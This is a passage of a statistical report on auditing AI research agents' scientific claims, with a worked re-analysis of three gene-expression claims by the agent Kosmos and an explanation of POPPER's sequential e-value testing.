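A student gets a high score on a hard exam. This is good evidence that she knows the material if someone who didn't know it would almost certainly have scored lower. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, use this example to explain when passing a test counts as evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo took the term *severity* from Popper, who never worked out how to measure it. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for a claim to pass severely:

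- The data agree with the claim.
- If the claim were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

The probability in the second condition is called the severity, and it depends on the exact claim. In one of Mayo's examples, 100 readings of water temperature average 152 °F, with a standard error of 1 °F. The claim that the true mean is above 150 °F has a severity of 0.98, because if the mean were 150 °F, 98% of samples would have given an average below 152 °F. The severity is 0.84 for the claim "above 151 °F" and only 0.16 for "above 153 °F".

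A claim that the true effect is larger than the estimate has a severity of 0.5, so an estimate slightly above the smallest effect of interest is not enough for a verdict of "supported". The whole interval should be above that smallest effect, as in the first row of the table. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, mention a trial of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine that built this requirement into its null hypothesis by setting efficacy at no more than 30% rather than at zero.

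Severity also applies to refutations. In the last two rows of the table, the claim that the hazard ratio is below 1.3 has a severity of 0.99 for the precise estimate and 0.84 for the imprecise one. Requiring the 90% interval to stay below 1.3 is equivalent to requiring a severity of at least 0.95.

In the Dutch breast cancer cohort, 77% of random signatures passed an ordinary significance test for survival. If an agent claims that its genes are special but they are no better than random ones, its signature would fail that test only 23% of the time. Passing therefore gives the claim a severity of about 0.23. Requiring the signature to beat 95% of random signatures raises the severity to about 0.95.

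*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo gives no general way to calculate the probability of the data if a claim is false. A claim can be false in many ways, and each implies a different probability. A random-signature audit tests only one of these possibilities, that the genes are no better than a random draw. But an agent that attributes a signature's performance to DNA repair could also be wrong because the genes mostly track proliferation. Such a signature could easily beat 95% of random ones, so the audit is a much weaker test of the explanation than of the choice of genes.

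### The odds that a passing claim is true

Mayo and Spanos stress that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. A laboratory that can follow up only a few of an agent's 100 claims also needs to know how probable each claim is. In *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) calculate the odds after the test by multiplying the odds before it by a likelihood ratio, which here is the power divided by the error rate (the probability that a false claim passes).

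Power cannot exceed 1, so passing a test multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most 1 divided by the test's false-positive rate. For the ordinary test in the Dutch cohort, this limit is 1/0.77, or about 1.3, so a pass is almost no evidence that the genes are special. For a valid 5% threshold based on random signatures, the limit is 20.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and the test has a power of 0.8 and an error rate of 5%. Then 80 true claims and 45 of the 900 false ones pass, so 64% of the 125 passing claims are true. If the auditor ignores co-expression and the real error rate is 29%, as in the earlier example with 50 genes, 261 false claims pass and only 23% of the passing claims are true. The next table gives the share of passing claims that are true under other starting assumptions, with power kept at 0.8.

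| Claims true before the test | Error rate 0.5% | Error rate 5% | Error rate 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 95% | 64% | 23% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% | 73% |

Retesting the 125 passing claims shows why the rule requires held-out data. If the second test is equally powerful and uses new patients, 64 of the 80 true claims and about two of the 45 false ones pass again, so 97% of the claims that pass both tests are true. With an error rate of 29% in both tests, that share falls to 46%. The drawback of retesting is that more true claims fail. After both tests, 36 of the original 100 have failed at least once, though most of them would be inconclusive rather than refuted under the three-way rule.

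These percentages are averages over all passing claims, and a claim that barely passes is weaker than average. Bayarri and colleagues give an upper limit, under fairly general assumptions, for the factor by which a p-value can multiply the odds: 1/(−*e* *p* ln *p*). For *p* = 0.05 the limit is about 2.5. For the 12-gene signature with a p-value of 0.038 it is about 3.0, so if the signature had a 10% chance of being special before the audit, it has at most a 25% chance afterwards. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that with the same 10% starting chance, even a result of *p* = 0.001 in a well-powered experiment has an 8% risk of being a false positive.

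The starting chance is the most disputed number in these calculations. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, warned that researchers who claim a discovery at *p* = 0.05 are wrong at least 30% of the time. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, replied that Colquhoun's 10% starting chance is "wholly unrealistic" for experimental science, but admitted that they did not know the true figure either. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, added that the figure has little meaning until someone says whether it covers all of science, one discipline or one researcher.

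An AI agent's earlier claims can be used to estimate how often its claims are true. If 12.5% of them passed a test with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, then about (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or 10%, were true. The estimate is rough because the power is usually a guess and the agent may do better in some fields than others.

### Who sets the threshold

Fewer false claims pass a stricter threshold, but fewer true ones do too. For the same 1,000 claims and number of patients, a normal approximation gives these results.

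| Threshold (one-sided) | True claims that pass, of 100 | False claims that pass, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 95 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 |
| 0.005 | 46 | 4 or 5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 gains 15 discoveries but adds 135 false leads. This is worthwhile if the benefit of a discovery is more than nine times the harm of a false lead. If each false lead wastes a $10,000 experiment, a laboratory should prefer 0.20 whenever it values a discovery at more than $90,000. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 loses about 34 discoveries and avoids about 40 false leads, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit of a discovery is less than about 1.2 times the harm of a false lead. That could be the case if doctors would change treatments because of the claim, since a false claim could then harm patients.

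The people who bear these costs should therefore set the threshold. For most of an agent's claims, that is the laboratory that would run the next experiment. The agent's developer is a poor choice because it benefits whenever a claim passes. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results, as Lakens and colleagues recommend for all research. If the auditor publishes the exact p-value and the interval, a laboratory with different costs can apply its own threshold.

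Statisticians disagree about whether to use fixed thresholds. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, trace the dispute from 2016, when the American Statistical Association issued a statement on the misuse of p-values. One group of researchers then proposed lowering the default threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They cited a large replication project in psychology, where 49% of results with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

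Lakens and colleagues replied that the difference could partly reflect researchers adjusting their analyses until they just reached 0.05. They also calculated that lowering the threshold to 0.005 while keeping 80% power takes 70% more participants in a two-sided comparison of two groups, and 88% more in a one-sided one. They want researchers to justify a threshold for each study instead.

Others wanted to drop thresholds altogether. A 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician* urged scientists to stop using the term "statistically significant" and to ignore thresholds when choosing which results to highlight. Their concern applies to audits, where p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide almost the same evidence but fall on opposite sides of a 0.05 threshold. Mayo and Hand object that a claim hasn't been tested if no result would count against it. They also expect that without thresholds, researchers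 could more easily present whatever looks good. In 2021, an American Statistical Association task force concluded that p-values and significance tests are important tools when researchers use them properly.

Mayo and Hand's argument seems stronger for audits of AI agents. An agent can make a persuasive case for almost any number, so someone has to decide in advance which numbers would count as failure. The critics are right that 0.05 has no special status, but the three-way rule reduces the harm from a sharp cutoff, because a claim that narrowly misses it is usually classed as inconclusive.

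### What "supported" means

A verdict of "supported" applies only to a specific association. For the 12-gene signature, it would mean that the score ranks patients by time to relapse better than at least 95% of random signatures, by a meaningful margin, in both the original patients and a new group. It would not mean that the genes cause relapse, that they act through the mechanism the agent described, or that a drug against them would work.

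Patra and Jha argue that a result supports a claim only if the study's design fits that claim, and that without random assignment, causal conclusions need further assumptions. The patients' gene expression was not randomly assigned, and adding a second cohort of the same kind does not change that.

### Useful but not unique

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good predictor because random genes predict just as well. Suppose an auditor tests two signatures in new patients. Signature A has a concordance index of 0.72 in a cancer where the median random signature reaches 0.70, and it beats 62% of random signatures. Signature B has an index of 0.58 in a cancer where the median is 0.50, and it beats 98% of random signatures.

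Signature A is a much better predictor than signature B, even though A fails the random-signature test and B passes it. B ranks patients only slightly better than guessing. For a doctor who wants to know which patients are likely to relapse, it doesn't matter that other genes would have worked as well as those in A.

Nusrat and Nusrat partly make this mistake with the 12-gene prostate signature from Kosmos. They downgrade it because many random signatures had hazard ratios at least as large, and conclude that it "does not capture a prognostic signal". Their comparison casts doubt on the choice of genes, but a signature can predict recurrence even if many random ones do too.

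To test a claim of usefulness, the auditor should compare the signature with what doctors already use, such as tumour stage and grade, and check whether adding the score improves prediction in new patients. Signature A could also fail this test if it only repeats what the grade shows. Agents often combine the two claims in one sentence, such as "these DNA repair genes predict relapse". The auditor can split it and give separate verdicts on whether the score predicts relapse and whether these genes predict it better than other genes.

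## A worked audit of three Kosmos claims

Nusrat and Nusrat posted their audit on 17 November 2025, thirteen days after Kosmos's developers described the system. They rebuilt the analysis behind each of three claims that Kosmos had made from public radiation datasets, and compared the results with those from random genes. The second claim contains two predictions, so the table has four rows.

| Claim | Samples | Random comparison | Result | Published verdict |
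|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | 10,000 five-gene sets | Correlation −0.40, p = 0.756 | Refuted |
| OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses certain genes | 16 breast cancer lines | 10,000 genes | Correlation 0.23, p = 0.341 | Not significant |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation induces others | The same 16 lines | 10,000 genes | Correlation 0.70, p = 0.0039 | Well supported |
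| Twelve genes predict recurrence of prostate cancer | 248 patients | 5,000 twelve-gene signatures | Concordance 0.613, p = 0.0166; log hazard ratio 0.899, p = 0.3738 | Ambiguous |

These figures come from Nusrat and Nusrat. This report adds the recalculations that follow each claim, and several are approximate because they use the published numbers without the raw data.

A p-value of 0.3738 from 5,000 draws is exactly 1,869/5,000, so Nusrat and Nusrat calculated the p-values in all four rows by dividing the count by the number of draws, without first adding one to both numbers. The correction hardly matters with this many draws, and would raise CDO1's p-value only from 0.0039 to 0.0040.

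### The damage response in four cell lines

When radiation breaks a cell's DNA, the cell starts a *DNA damage response*, a network of signals that leads to repair or cell death. The protein p53 is a central part of this response and switches on many genes. Kosmos generated the claim that cell lines with a greater capacity for this response before irradiation switch on p53's target genes more strongly afterwards.

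The data come from *Transcriptional modulation induced by ionizing radiation* (2011), for which Rashi-Elkeles, Elkon and colleagues gave five human cell lines a radiation dose of 5 gray. Four lines had complete data: skin fibroblasts, a melanoma, a liver cancer and a line of blood cells. For each line, Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the pre-irradiation expression of five genes that Kosmos had named. They compared this score with the average change in expression of nine p53 target genes six hours after irradiation.

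Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value with its rank, was −0.40, so the lines with higher scores had slightly weaker p53 responses, the opposite of what Kosmos had claimed. Of the random five-gene sets, 75.6% gave a correlation at least this strong in either direction.

With only four lines, that number is easy to check by hand. If *d* is the difference between a line's two ranks, Spearman's correlation for four lines is 1 − Σ*d*²/10. The 24 ways to match the ranks give only 11 distinct values.

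| Strength of the correlation, ignoring sign | Orderings that give it | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2/24 = 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8/24 = 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10/24 = 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 22/24 = 0.92 |
| 0 | 2 | 24/24 = 1 |

Of the 24 possible orderings of the four lines, 18 are at least as strong as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 0.75. The 10,000 random gene sets gave 0.756, with a standard error of 0.004. Random gene sets therefore order the four lines more or less at random, and the simulation added almost no information beyond the count of orderings.

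Nusrat and Nusrat also mention an ordinary Spearman test with a p-value of about 0.60. That figure matches the usual *t*-distribution approximation, which is unsuitable for four samples. For a perfect ordering, it would give a p-value of zero, when the true value is 0.083.

The main problem with this test, shown in the first row of the table, is that no result from four cell lines could have passed it at the 5% level. A one-tailed test would have been more appropriate because Kosmos predicted a direction, but only a perfect ordering would have passed it (p = 1/24, or 0.042). Including the fifth cell line would have helped a little by lowering the smallest possible two-sided p-value to 2/120, or 0.017, but still only a perfect ordering would have given a p-value below 0.05.

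The result doesn't refute the claim either, because that would require evidence that the true correlation is too small to matter. A standard approximation for correlations, which is least reliable with so few samples, gives a 90% interval from −0.97 to 0.84, so the only positive correlations it excludes are those above 0.84. By the same approximation, a true correlation of 0.7 would produce an estimate of −0.40 or lower about one time in ten.

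"Inconclusive" therefore fits better than "refuted". In the short abstract on the preprint's listing page, Nusrat and Nusrat accurately write that the hypothesis "was not supported", but they are wrong to go from that to a "false hypothesis" later in the same abstract.

Kosmos still should not have presented the relationship as an interesting discovery. Four cell lines from four different tissues could not establish a general rule, and Rashi-Elkeles and colleagues had already reported that most of the responses they measured were specific to one line. A one-tailed test would need about 24 lines to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 12 lines for a correlation of 0.7.

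### OGT in 16 breast cancer lines

The second, larger dataset is GEO's *Gene expression profiling in response to radiation treatment in breast cancer* (2015), which covers 16 varied breast cancer cell lines that received either no radiation or 5 gray. Kosmos proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, regulate how strongly the lines respond. OGT encodes an enzyme that attaches a sugar to other proteins, and CDO1 encodes one that breaks down the amino acid cysteine.

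To measure the response, Nusrat and Nusrat computed each gene's change in expression 24 hours after irradiation and kept the 250 genes whose change varied most between lines. They clustered these genes into three groups that changed in similar ways across the lines. The group with the most negative average change became the repressed module, and the one with the most positive average change became the induced module. A line's score on a module is the average change of the module's genes in that line.

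OGT's correlation with the repressed module was 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes did at least as well. Nusrat and Nusrat note that OGT missed their threshold, but their summary omits it and counts the second claim as a success because of CDO1. A fairer tally would have listed OGT and CDO1 separately, making four entries.

If the claim means that lines with more OGT repress these genes more strongly, the correlation should have been negative, but it was positive. The 90% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.60, and even a correlation of −0.22 would account for only about 5% of the differences between lines, too little to say that OGT predicts the response. On this reading, the data refute the OGT claim, and the evidence against it is much stronger than the evidence against the p53 claim.

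One reservation is that Kosmos reported a correlation between OGT and the module, while there was almost none in the rebuilt analysis. Kosmos may have made an error, or the 250-gene, three-cluster procedure may have produced a different module from the one Kosmos used. Comparing the two gene lists would show which.

### How many genes CDO1 had to beat

CDO1 did far better. Its correlation with the induced module was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes correlated as strongly, an empirical p-value of 0.0039. An ordinary test of a correlation of 0.70 in 16 samples gives a p-value of about 0.0025. The two p-values are close because random genes correlate this strongly with the module only slightly more often than unrelated genes would. The induced module, unlike breast cancer survival, therefore does not seem to follow a signal that most genes share.

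Still, 0.39% of 10,000 genes is 39 genes. A laboratory planning to study CDO1 would want to know which genes these are, because each predicts the response at least as well as CDO1, and some may have a more obvious connection to radiation.

The p-value also assumes that Kosmos did not choose CDO1 by searching the data. If it looked at several independent genes and reported the best one, the corrected p-value rises quickly with the number of genes.

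| Independent candidates | Corrected p-value for CDO1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 0.0078 |
| 13 | 0.0495 |
| 14 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 0.18 |
| 166 | 0.48 |

With 14 or more candidates, CDO1 no longer passes at the 5% level. The last row uses the average number of data-analysis runs per objective that Mitchener and colleagues reported, and assumes that each run tested one gene. This is a rough guide, because many runs would have done other things and a single run can test thousands of genes.

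Nusrat and Nusrat do not say how many genes Kosmos considered, but they write that they have put the prompts and Kosmos's reports online, and those files are the natural place to start counting. They suggest that Kosmos combined correlations with literature on metabolism and stress, which may have guided it to CDO1. Every gene Kosmos tested counts as a candidate, even if it was dropped or left out of the final report, but genes it only read about do not.

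CDO1's rank is a weak clue to whether Kosmos found it through a screen. If Kosmos had screened the whole dataset for the strongest correlation with this exact score, it should have reported one of the genes that ranked above CDO1. So it probably did not run that screen, unless its version of the module was different. It could still have screened a smaller set of genes. The best of about 250 randomly chosen genes would on average reach CDO1's rank, and a list of metabolic genes could easily be that long.

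Nusrat and Nusrat propose that hypotheses drawing on both data and prior knowledge may be more likely to hold up, with CDO1 as their example. But OGT, which Kosmos proposed in the same analysis, failed even though prior knowledge was available for it too. The audit cites earlier research that ties OGT to DNA damage signalling.

### Tumour subtype and the choice of response

A second worry is that CDO1 may only mark the subtype of the cell line. *FAS Death Receptor* (Horton, Siamakpour-Reihani and colleagues, 2015), the study that produced the data, found that the lines whose expression changed significantly after irradiation were mostly luminal. Expression in basal-like and HER2-positive lines changed very little.

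If subtype correlated at 0.84 with both CDO1 and the induced module, it would account for the whole 0.70 correlation between them. If it correlated at 0.7 with both, adjusting for subtype would leave a correlation of 0.41, with a p-value of about 0.13 in 16 cell lines. Nobody has published the actual correlations with subtype, but an auditor with the data could compute them in minutes, since the subtypes of common breast cancer lines are well known.

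There is also some evidence that subtype is not the whole explanation. Basal-like and luminal lines express a great many genes differently, so if the module score only separated the two, far more than 0.39% of random genes should probably have matched CDO1.

Kosmos describes the induced module as typical of basal-like lines, but Horton and colleagues found that those lines barely responded to radiation. This discrepancy may arise because the audit defined the module as the cluster with the highest average change, even if that change is small. An auditor should therefore check how strongly radiation induces these genes before asking what predicts the induction.

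The response score has another weakness, which the p53 test shares. The score measures the change from the unirradiated samples, which also supply the CDO1 expression values. A measurement error in one of these samples affects both numbers and can make them correlate. Comparing CDO1 with random genes accounts for part of this problem, because their expression is measured in the same samples. If a dataset includes replicates, the auditor can remove more of the problem by taking CDO1 expression from one replicate and the response baseline from another.

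### Where CDO1 could be tested next

The same research group also collected tumour samples from 32 patients before and after radiation, and the expression data are in GEO (2018). An auditor could check whether patients with higher CDO1 expression before treatment show a stronger change in the induced genes. Horton and colleagues describe the tumours as luminal, so differences between luminal and basal-like tumours could not produce a correlation here.

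With 32 patients, a one-tailed test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 about 90% of the time and one of 0.3 about half the time. A failure would need careful interpretation, though, because tumours also contain non-cancer cells, and CDO1 may vary less within one subtype. The auditor would also have to settle the list of induced genes from the cell lines first, instead of deriving a new one from the patients.

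Passing that test would support the association, but Kosmos used the word "regulators", and showing regulation requires an experiment. *Toward genomic personalization of breast cancer radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, describes how Speers and colleagues started much as Kosmos did, by looking for genes whose expression correlated with cell survival after radiation, also in 16 breast cancer lines. They found 147 candidates. They then silenced some of the top-ranked genes in a resistant line, which made the cells 1.2 to 1.4 times as sensitive to radiation. Finally, they used data from 343 patients to train a model that predicts recurrence.

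CDO1 is at the first of these stages. Speers and colleagues also measured whether cells survived, which is a more direct guide to whether radiation works than a change in expression after 24 hours. In their cell lines, survival was unrelated to subtype.

The 90% interval for CDO1's correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.87, and a gene needs a correlation of roughly 0.5 to beat 95% of random genes in 16 lines. In a repeat with 16 new lines, CDO1 would pass again almost nine times in ten if its true correlation is 0.70, but only about half the time if it is 0.50. The lower value is quite plausible, because a gene chosen for its strong correlation usually has a weaker one in new data.

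Under the three-way rule, a claim without held-out data is at best inconclusive. CDO1 passed in the original data and is the most promising of the four predictions, but "well supported" overstates the evidence.

### A hazard ratio without a scale

The third claim concerns prostate cancer. Jain, Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of a Metastatic Assay using biopsies to improve risk stratification*, measured gene expression in biopsies from 248 men who had radiotherapy, nearly all with hormone treatment as well. Median follow-up was 99 months. Recurrence here means *biochemical* recurrence, a renewed rise in PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to monitor the disease.

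Kosmos proposed 12 genes whose average expression should predict recurrence. Nusrat and Nusrat found a concordance index of 0.613, which only 1.66% of the random signatures reached. The hazard ratio was 2.46 (log hazard ratio 0.899), and 37.38% of the random signatures had a hazard ratio at least as far from 1. Nusrat and Nusrat concluded that the signature had some real signal but was not unique, and called the result ambiguous.

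The two comparisons conflict mainly because a hazard ratio depends on the spread of the score, and Nusrat and Nusrat do not report dividing the scores by their standard deviations first.

In the original study, Jain and colleagues tested a 70-gene score in the same 248 men. The score ranked the men about as well as Kosmos's signature did, but its hazard ratio looks much smaller.

An approximation puts the two on the same scale. In a Cox model, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about 1/(*s*√*D*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the score and *D* is the number of recurrences. Multiplying the log hazard ratio by *s* therefore gives about *z*/√*D*, where *z* is the log hazard ratio divided by its standard error. The published p-value of 0.007 for Kosmos's signature corresponds to a *z* of 2.70, and Jain and colleagues counted 65 failures.

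| | Kosmos's 12 genes | 70-gene score |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance index, published | 0.613 | 0.62 |
| Hazard ratio per unit, published | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| Hazard ratio per standard deviation, recalculated | about 1.40 | about 1.49 |

On a common scale, the order reverses and agrees with the concordance index.

The same approximation can explain the p-value of 0.3738. Kosmos's published results are consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.37 units for its score. Suppose the random signatures had nothing to do with recurrence and their scores all had the same standard deviation. For 37.38% of them to have a log hazard ratio beyond 0.899, that standard deviation would have to be about 0.12 units, a third of Kosmos's. One unit would then be eight standard deviations, a larger difference than any two patients in the study are likely to show. Real random signatures vary by different amounts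 and some predict recurrence, so 0.12 is only a typical value. But a difference in spread is enough by itself to produce the ambiguous result.

### Repairing the comparison

An auditor with the data could repair the test as follows.

1. Divide each signature's scores by their standard deviation across the 248 patients.
2. Refit the Cox model for Kosmos's signature and for all 5,000 random ones.
3. Compare the new log hazard ratios in the direction that Kosmos predicted.

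The result would probably be much closer to 0.0166 than to 0.3738, because a standardised hazard ratio and a concordance index measure nearly the same thing. Reporting both would therefore add little. The claim was about ranking patients, so the auditor should choose the concordance index in advance and use it to judge the claim.

The concordance comparison may favor Kosmos's genes for reasons unrelated to recurrence. The genes must be unusual in some way if their score varies three times as much as a typical random score. Co-expression alone could explain the difference only if the 12 genes had an average correlation of about 0.7, assuming that the random genes were uncorrelated and equally variable. More likely, Kosmos's genes are also more strongly expressed or more variable than most. Many genes on a microarray are barely active in a given tissue, and an average of 12 of those is mostly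 noise, so Kosmos's score could easily outperform it. Using random genes with similar expression and variance would be a stricter test and could raise the p-value.

Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the signature largely measures proliferation, and cite the breast cancer results of Venet and colleagues. Unlike in those results, most of the random signatures here had an index close to 0.5, so they did not predict recurrence. This agrees with Shimoni's figure of 1% for prostate cancer. The 12 genes could still track proliferation. Jain and colleagues mention a commercial score based on cell-cycle genes that predicted recurrence in 141 men after radiotherapy. Correlating Kosmos's score with a proliferation index would be an easy check.

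The search matters even more here than it did for CDO1. If Kosmos tried four independent signatures and reported the best, the corrected p-value for the concordance index is 0.065. An agent choosing 12 genes from thousands could easily have tried more than four combinations.

Whether the score would help doctors is a separate question. Its concordance index for biochemical recurrence in this cohort was 0.613, compared with only 0.52 for CAPRA, a standard risk score based on clinical information. But Kosmos's index is likely to fall in new patients, because Kosmos had already analysed this cohort when it proposed the signature. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, had fixed their 70 genes beforehand. The 90% interval for the Kosmos score's hazard ratio per standard deviation is about 1.14 to 1.71, which includes 1.3, the smallest effect of interest used earlier.

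The right verdict for the third claim is therefore "inconclusive", which is close to the published one, but the hazard ratio comparison provides no evidence for that conclusion.

### Five p-values together

The audit produced five p-values. Nusrat and Nusrat judged each against 0.05 without correcting for multiple testing. The table lists the p-values in ascending order, with the results of two corrections.

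| Result | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDO1 | 0.0039 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Signature, concordance index | 0.0166 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| OGT | 0.341 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Signature, hazard ratio | 0.3738 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| DNA damage genes | 0.756 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Holm's procedure keeps only CDO1, while Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps the concordance result.

The signature's result is fragile. If the auditor drops the flawed hazard ratio test, four p-values remain and Holm's second limit rises to 0.01667. The concordance result then passes with its published p-value of 0.0166, but fails if the auditor adds one to both the count and the number of draws, which raises the p-value to 0.0168. The Monte Carlo error is about 0.002, ten times the difference between these two p-values.

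Nusrat and Nusrat counted random signatures with an index at or above 0.613, but they do not say whether a random signature could also score highly by predicting in the opposite direction. If it could not, the test was one-tailed, and a two-tailed version would give a p-value of roughly 0.033, which would fail both corrections.

Neither correction covers anything that Kosmos tried before the audit began. They deal only with the auditors' own tests.

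### Stated limitations and later developments

Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that random gene sets treat genes as exchangeable, although genes in the same pathway depend on one another. They matched the sets only by size, using the same expression data, and suggest that later audits could also preserve expression levels or the number of network partners. They also note that their tests used the datasets Kosmos had already analysed and could confirm associations but not causes.

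Nusrat and Nusrat's list of limitations omits the three problems that change the verdicts most: the lack of power with four cell lines, the unknown size of Kosmos's search and the scale of the hazard ratio. They mention the small sample when they report the p53 result, but still call the claim refuted. Readers can see two of the three problems only because the paper reports its sample sizes and test statistics in full. Nusrat and Nusrat used public data and fixed random seeds, but they share their code only on request, so anyone who wants to rerun the tests has to ask for it or write their own.

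The audit also gives little information about how reliable Kosmos is in general. With one success in three claims, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%, and the paper doesn't explain how Nusrat and Nusrat picked these claims. The experts who checked 102 statements for Kosmos's developers provide a much better estimate, although they did not compare any of them with random genes.

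In February 2026, the preprint's listing still showed only the original version, and Kosmos's developers do not appear to have published a reply. They have since announced that Kosmos can find and download public datasets by itself at various stages of a run (Yiu and Mitchener, 2026, *Expanding Kosmos' Data Access Capabilities*). Kosmos could in principle use this ability to look for the missing held-out data, in the form of a second cohort, before reporting a signature. The second cohort would count as independent evidence only if Kosmos settled on the signature first and reported every cohort it tried, including those in which the signature failed.

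### Published and revised verdicts

The revised verdicts apply the three-way rule to the published figures. The table lists each of Kosmos's claims about CDO1 and the 12 genes separately, which gives six predictions. Four are "inconclusive", for different reasons.

| Prediction | Published verdict | Revised verdict | Main reason | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA damage genes predict the p53 response | Refuted | Inconclusive | No ordering of four lines can give a two-sided p-value below 0.083 | About 24 cell lines |
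| OGT predicts repression | Not significant | Refuted, if the rebuilt module matches Kosmos's | The correlation has the wrong sign, and the interval excludes any useful effect in the right direction | Kosmos's own list of repressed genes |
| CDO1 predicts induction | Well supported | Inconclusive; passed in the original data | Unknown number of candidates, possible confounding by subtype, no held-out data | A count of the candidates, then the 32 patients |
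| CDO1 regulates the response | Left for further study | Not tested | A correlation cannot show regulation | Silencing CDO1 and irradiating the cells |
| The 12-gene score predicts recurrence | Ambiguous | Inconclusive; passed in the original data | Kosmos had already analysed the same patients | A new cohort |
| These 12 genes predict recurrence better than others | Ambiguous | Inconclusive; passed in the original data on concordance | Four candidate signatures would be enough to undo the result, and the random genes were matched only on number | Matched random genes, standardised scores and a new cohort |

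## Letting agents run the audit

One run of Kosmos can produce 100 claims, and few laboratories have time to audit each of them as closely as the three above. The obvious solution is to have another agent do it. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of language-model agents that tests claims in rounds against a collection of datasets. Many of the paper's test claims have the form "gene A regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another.

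1. A *design agent* proposes a test with its own null hypothesis, which should be true if the claim is false. If gene A does not regulate interleukin-2, for example, its expression should not rise and fall with that of interleukin-2 across tissues. The agent criticises and revises the proposal before passing it on.
2. A *relevance checker*, which is also a language model, scores how strongly the test bears on the claim. The design agent has to replace a test that scores too low.
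3. An *execution agent* writes and runs the code for the test and reports a single p-value.
4. A fixed formula turns the p-value into an *e-value* and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product is large enough, POPPER declares the claim validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a set limit.

POPPER is named after Karl Popper, but like ordinary significance tests, its tests try to reject the null hypothesis rather than the scientist's claim. It also has only two verdicts, so if the evidence falls short, the agent that writes the summary has to call the hypothesis false. An auditor should read that verdict as "inconclusive".

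### From p-values to e-values

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet in the betting test for random draws, so a large value is evidence against the null hypothesis.

POPPER computes it as

*e* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1),

where *κ* is a constant between 0 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, an exact p-value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is

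∫₀¹ *κp*^(*κ* − 1) d*p* = 1^*κ* − 0^*κ* = 1.

The published examples match *κ* = 0.5, which makes the formula 0.5/√*p*. A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

Multiplying e-values lets the agent stop after any round. Under the null hypothesis, each new e-value averages at most 1 regardless of earlier results, so the product cannot grow on average. The product still averages at most 1 when the agent stops, just as a gambler who plays only fair games can't expect to profit by choosing when to leave. A non-negative number that averages at most 1 can reach 10 at most one time in ten, so a threshold of 10 limits the error rate to 10%.

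P-values offer no such protection. An agent that runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.10 will validate a false claim 41% of the time.

### ZAP70 in four rounds

Huang and colleagues show a run that uses a threshold of 10 to test the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2. The e-values in the table are calculated from the published p-values.

| Round | What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Product |
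|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether ZAP70's protein physically interacts with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70 expression correlates with that of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Whether DNA variants that affect ZAP70 expression also affect the pathway in immune cells | None, because the test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
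| 4 | Whether rare variants that alter ZAP70's protein are associated with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The published total is 30.78, and the small difference comes from rounding. The paper gives no e-value for round 3, and its pseudocode leaves failed tests out of the product. But without a third factor the total would be about 61, so the program must have counted the failure as 0.5, the e-value for a p-value of 1. This is safer, because an agent could otherwise keep a low e-value out of the total by abandoning any test that was going badly.

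Being free to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. At the 10% level, a single test with a fixed plan needs a p-value of 0.10 to pass, but a single test in POPPER needs 0.0025, because its e-value, 0.5/√p, must reach 10. Two equally strong tests need p-values of 0.025 each, three need 0.054 and five need about 0.10. Every p-value above 0.25 lowers the product of the e-values. An ordinary p-value is better for a random-signature audit with one planned comparison. E-values are useful when nobody knows in advance how many tests a claim will need.

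### Error rates on shuffled data

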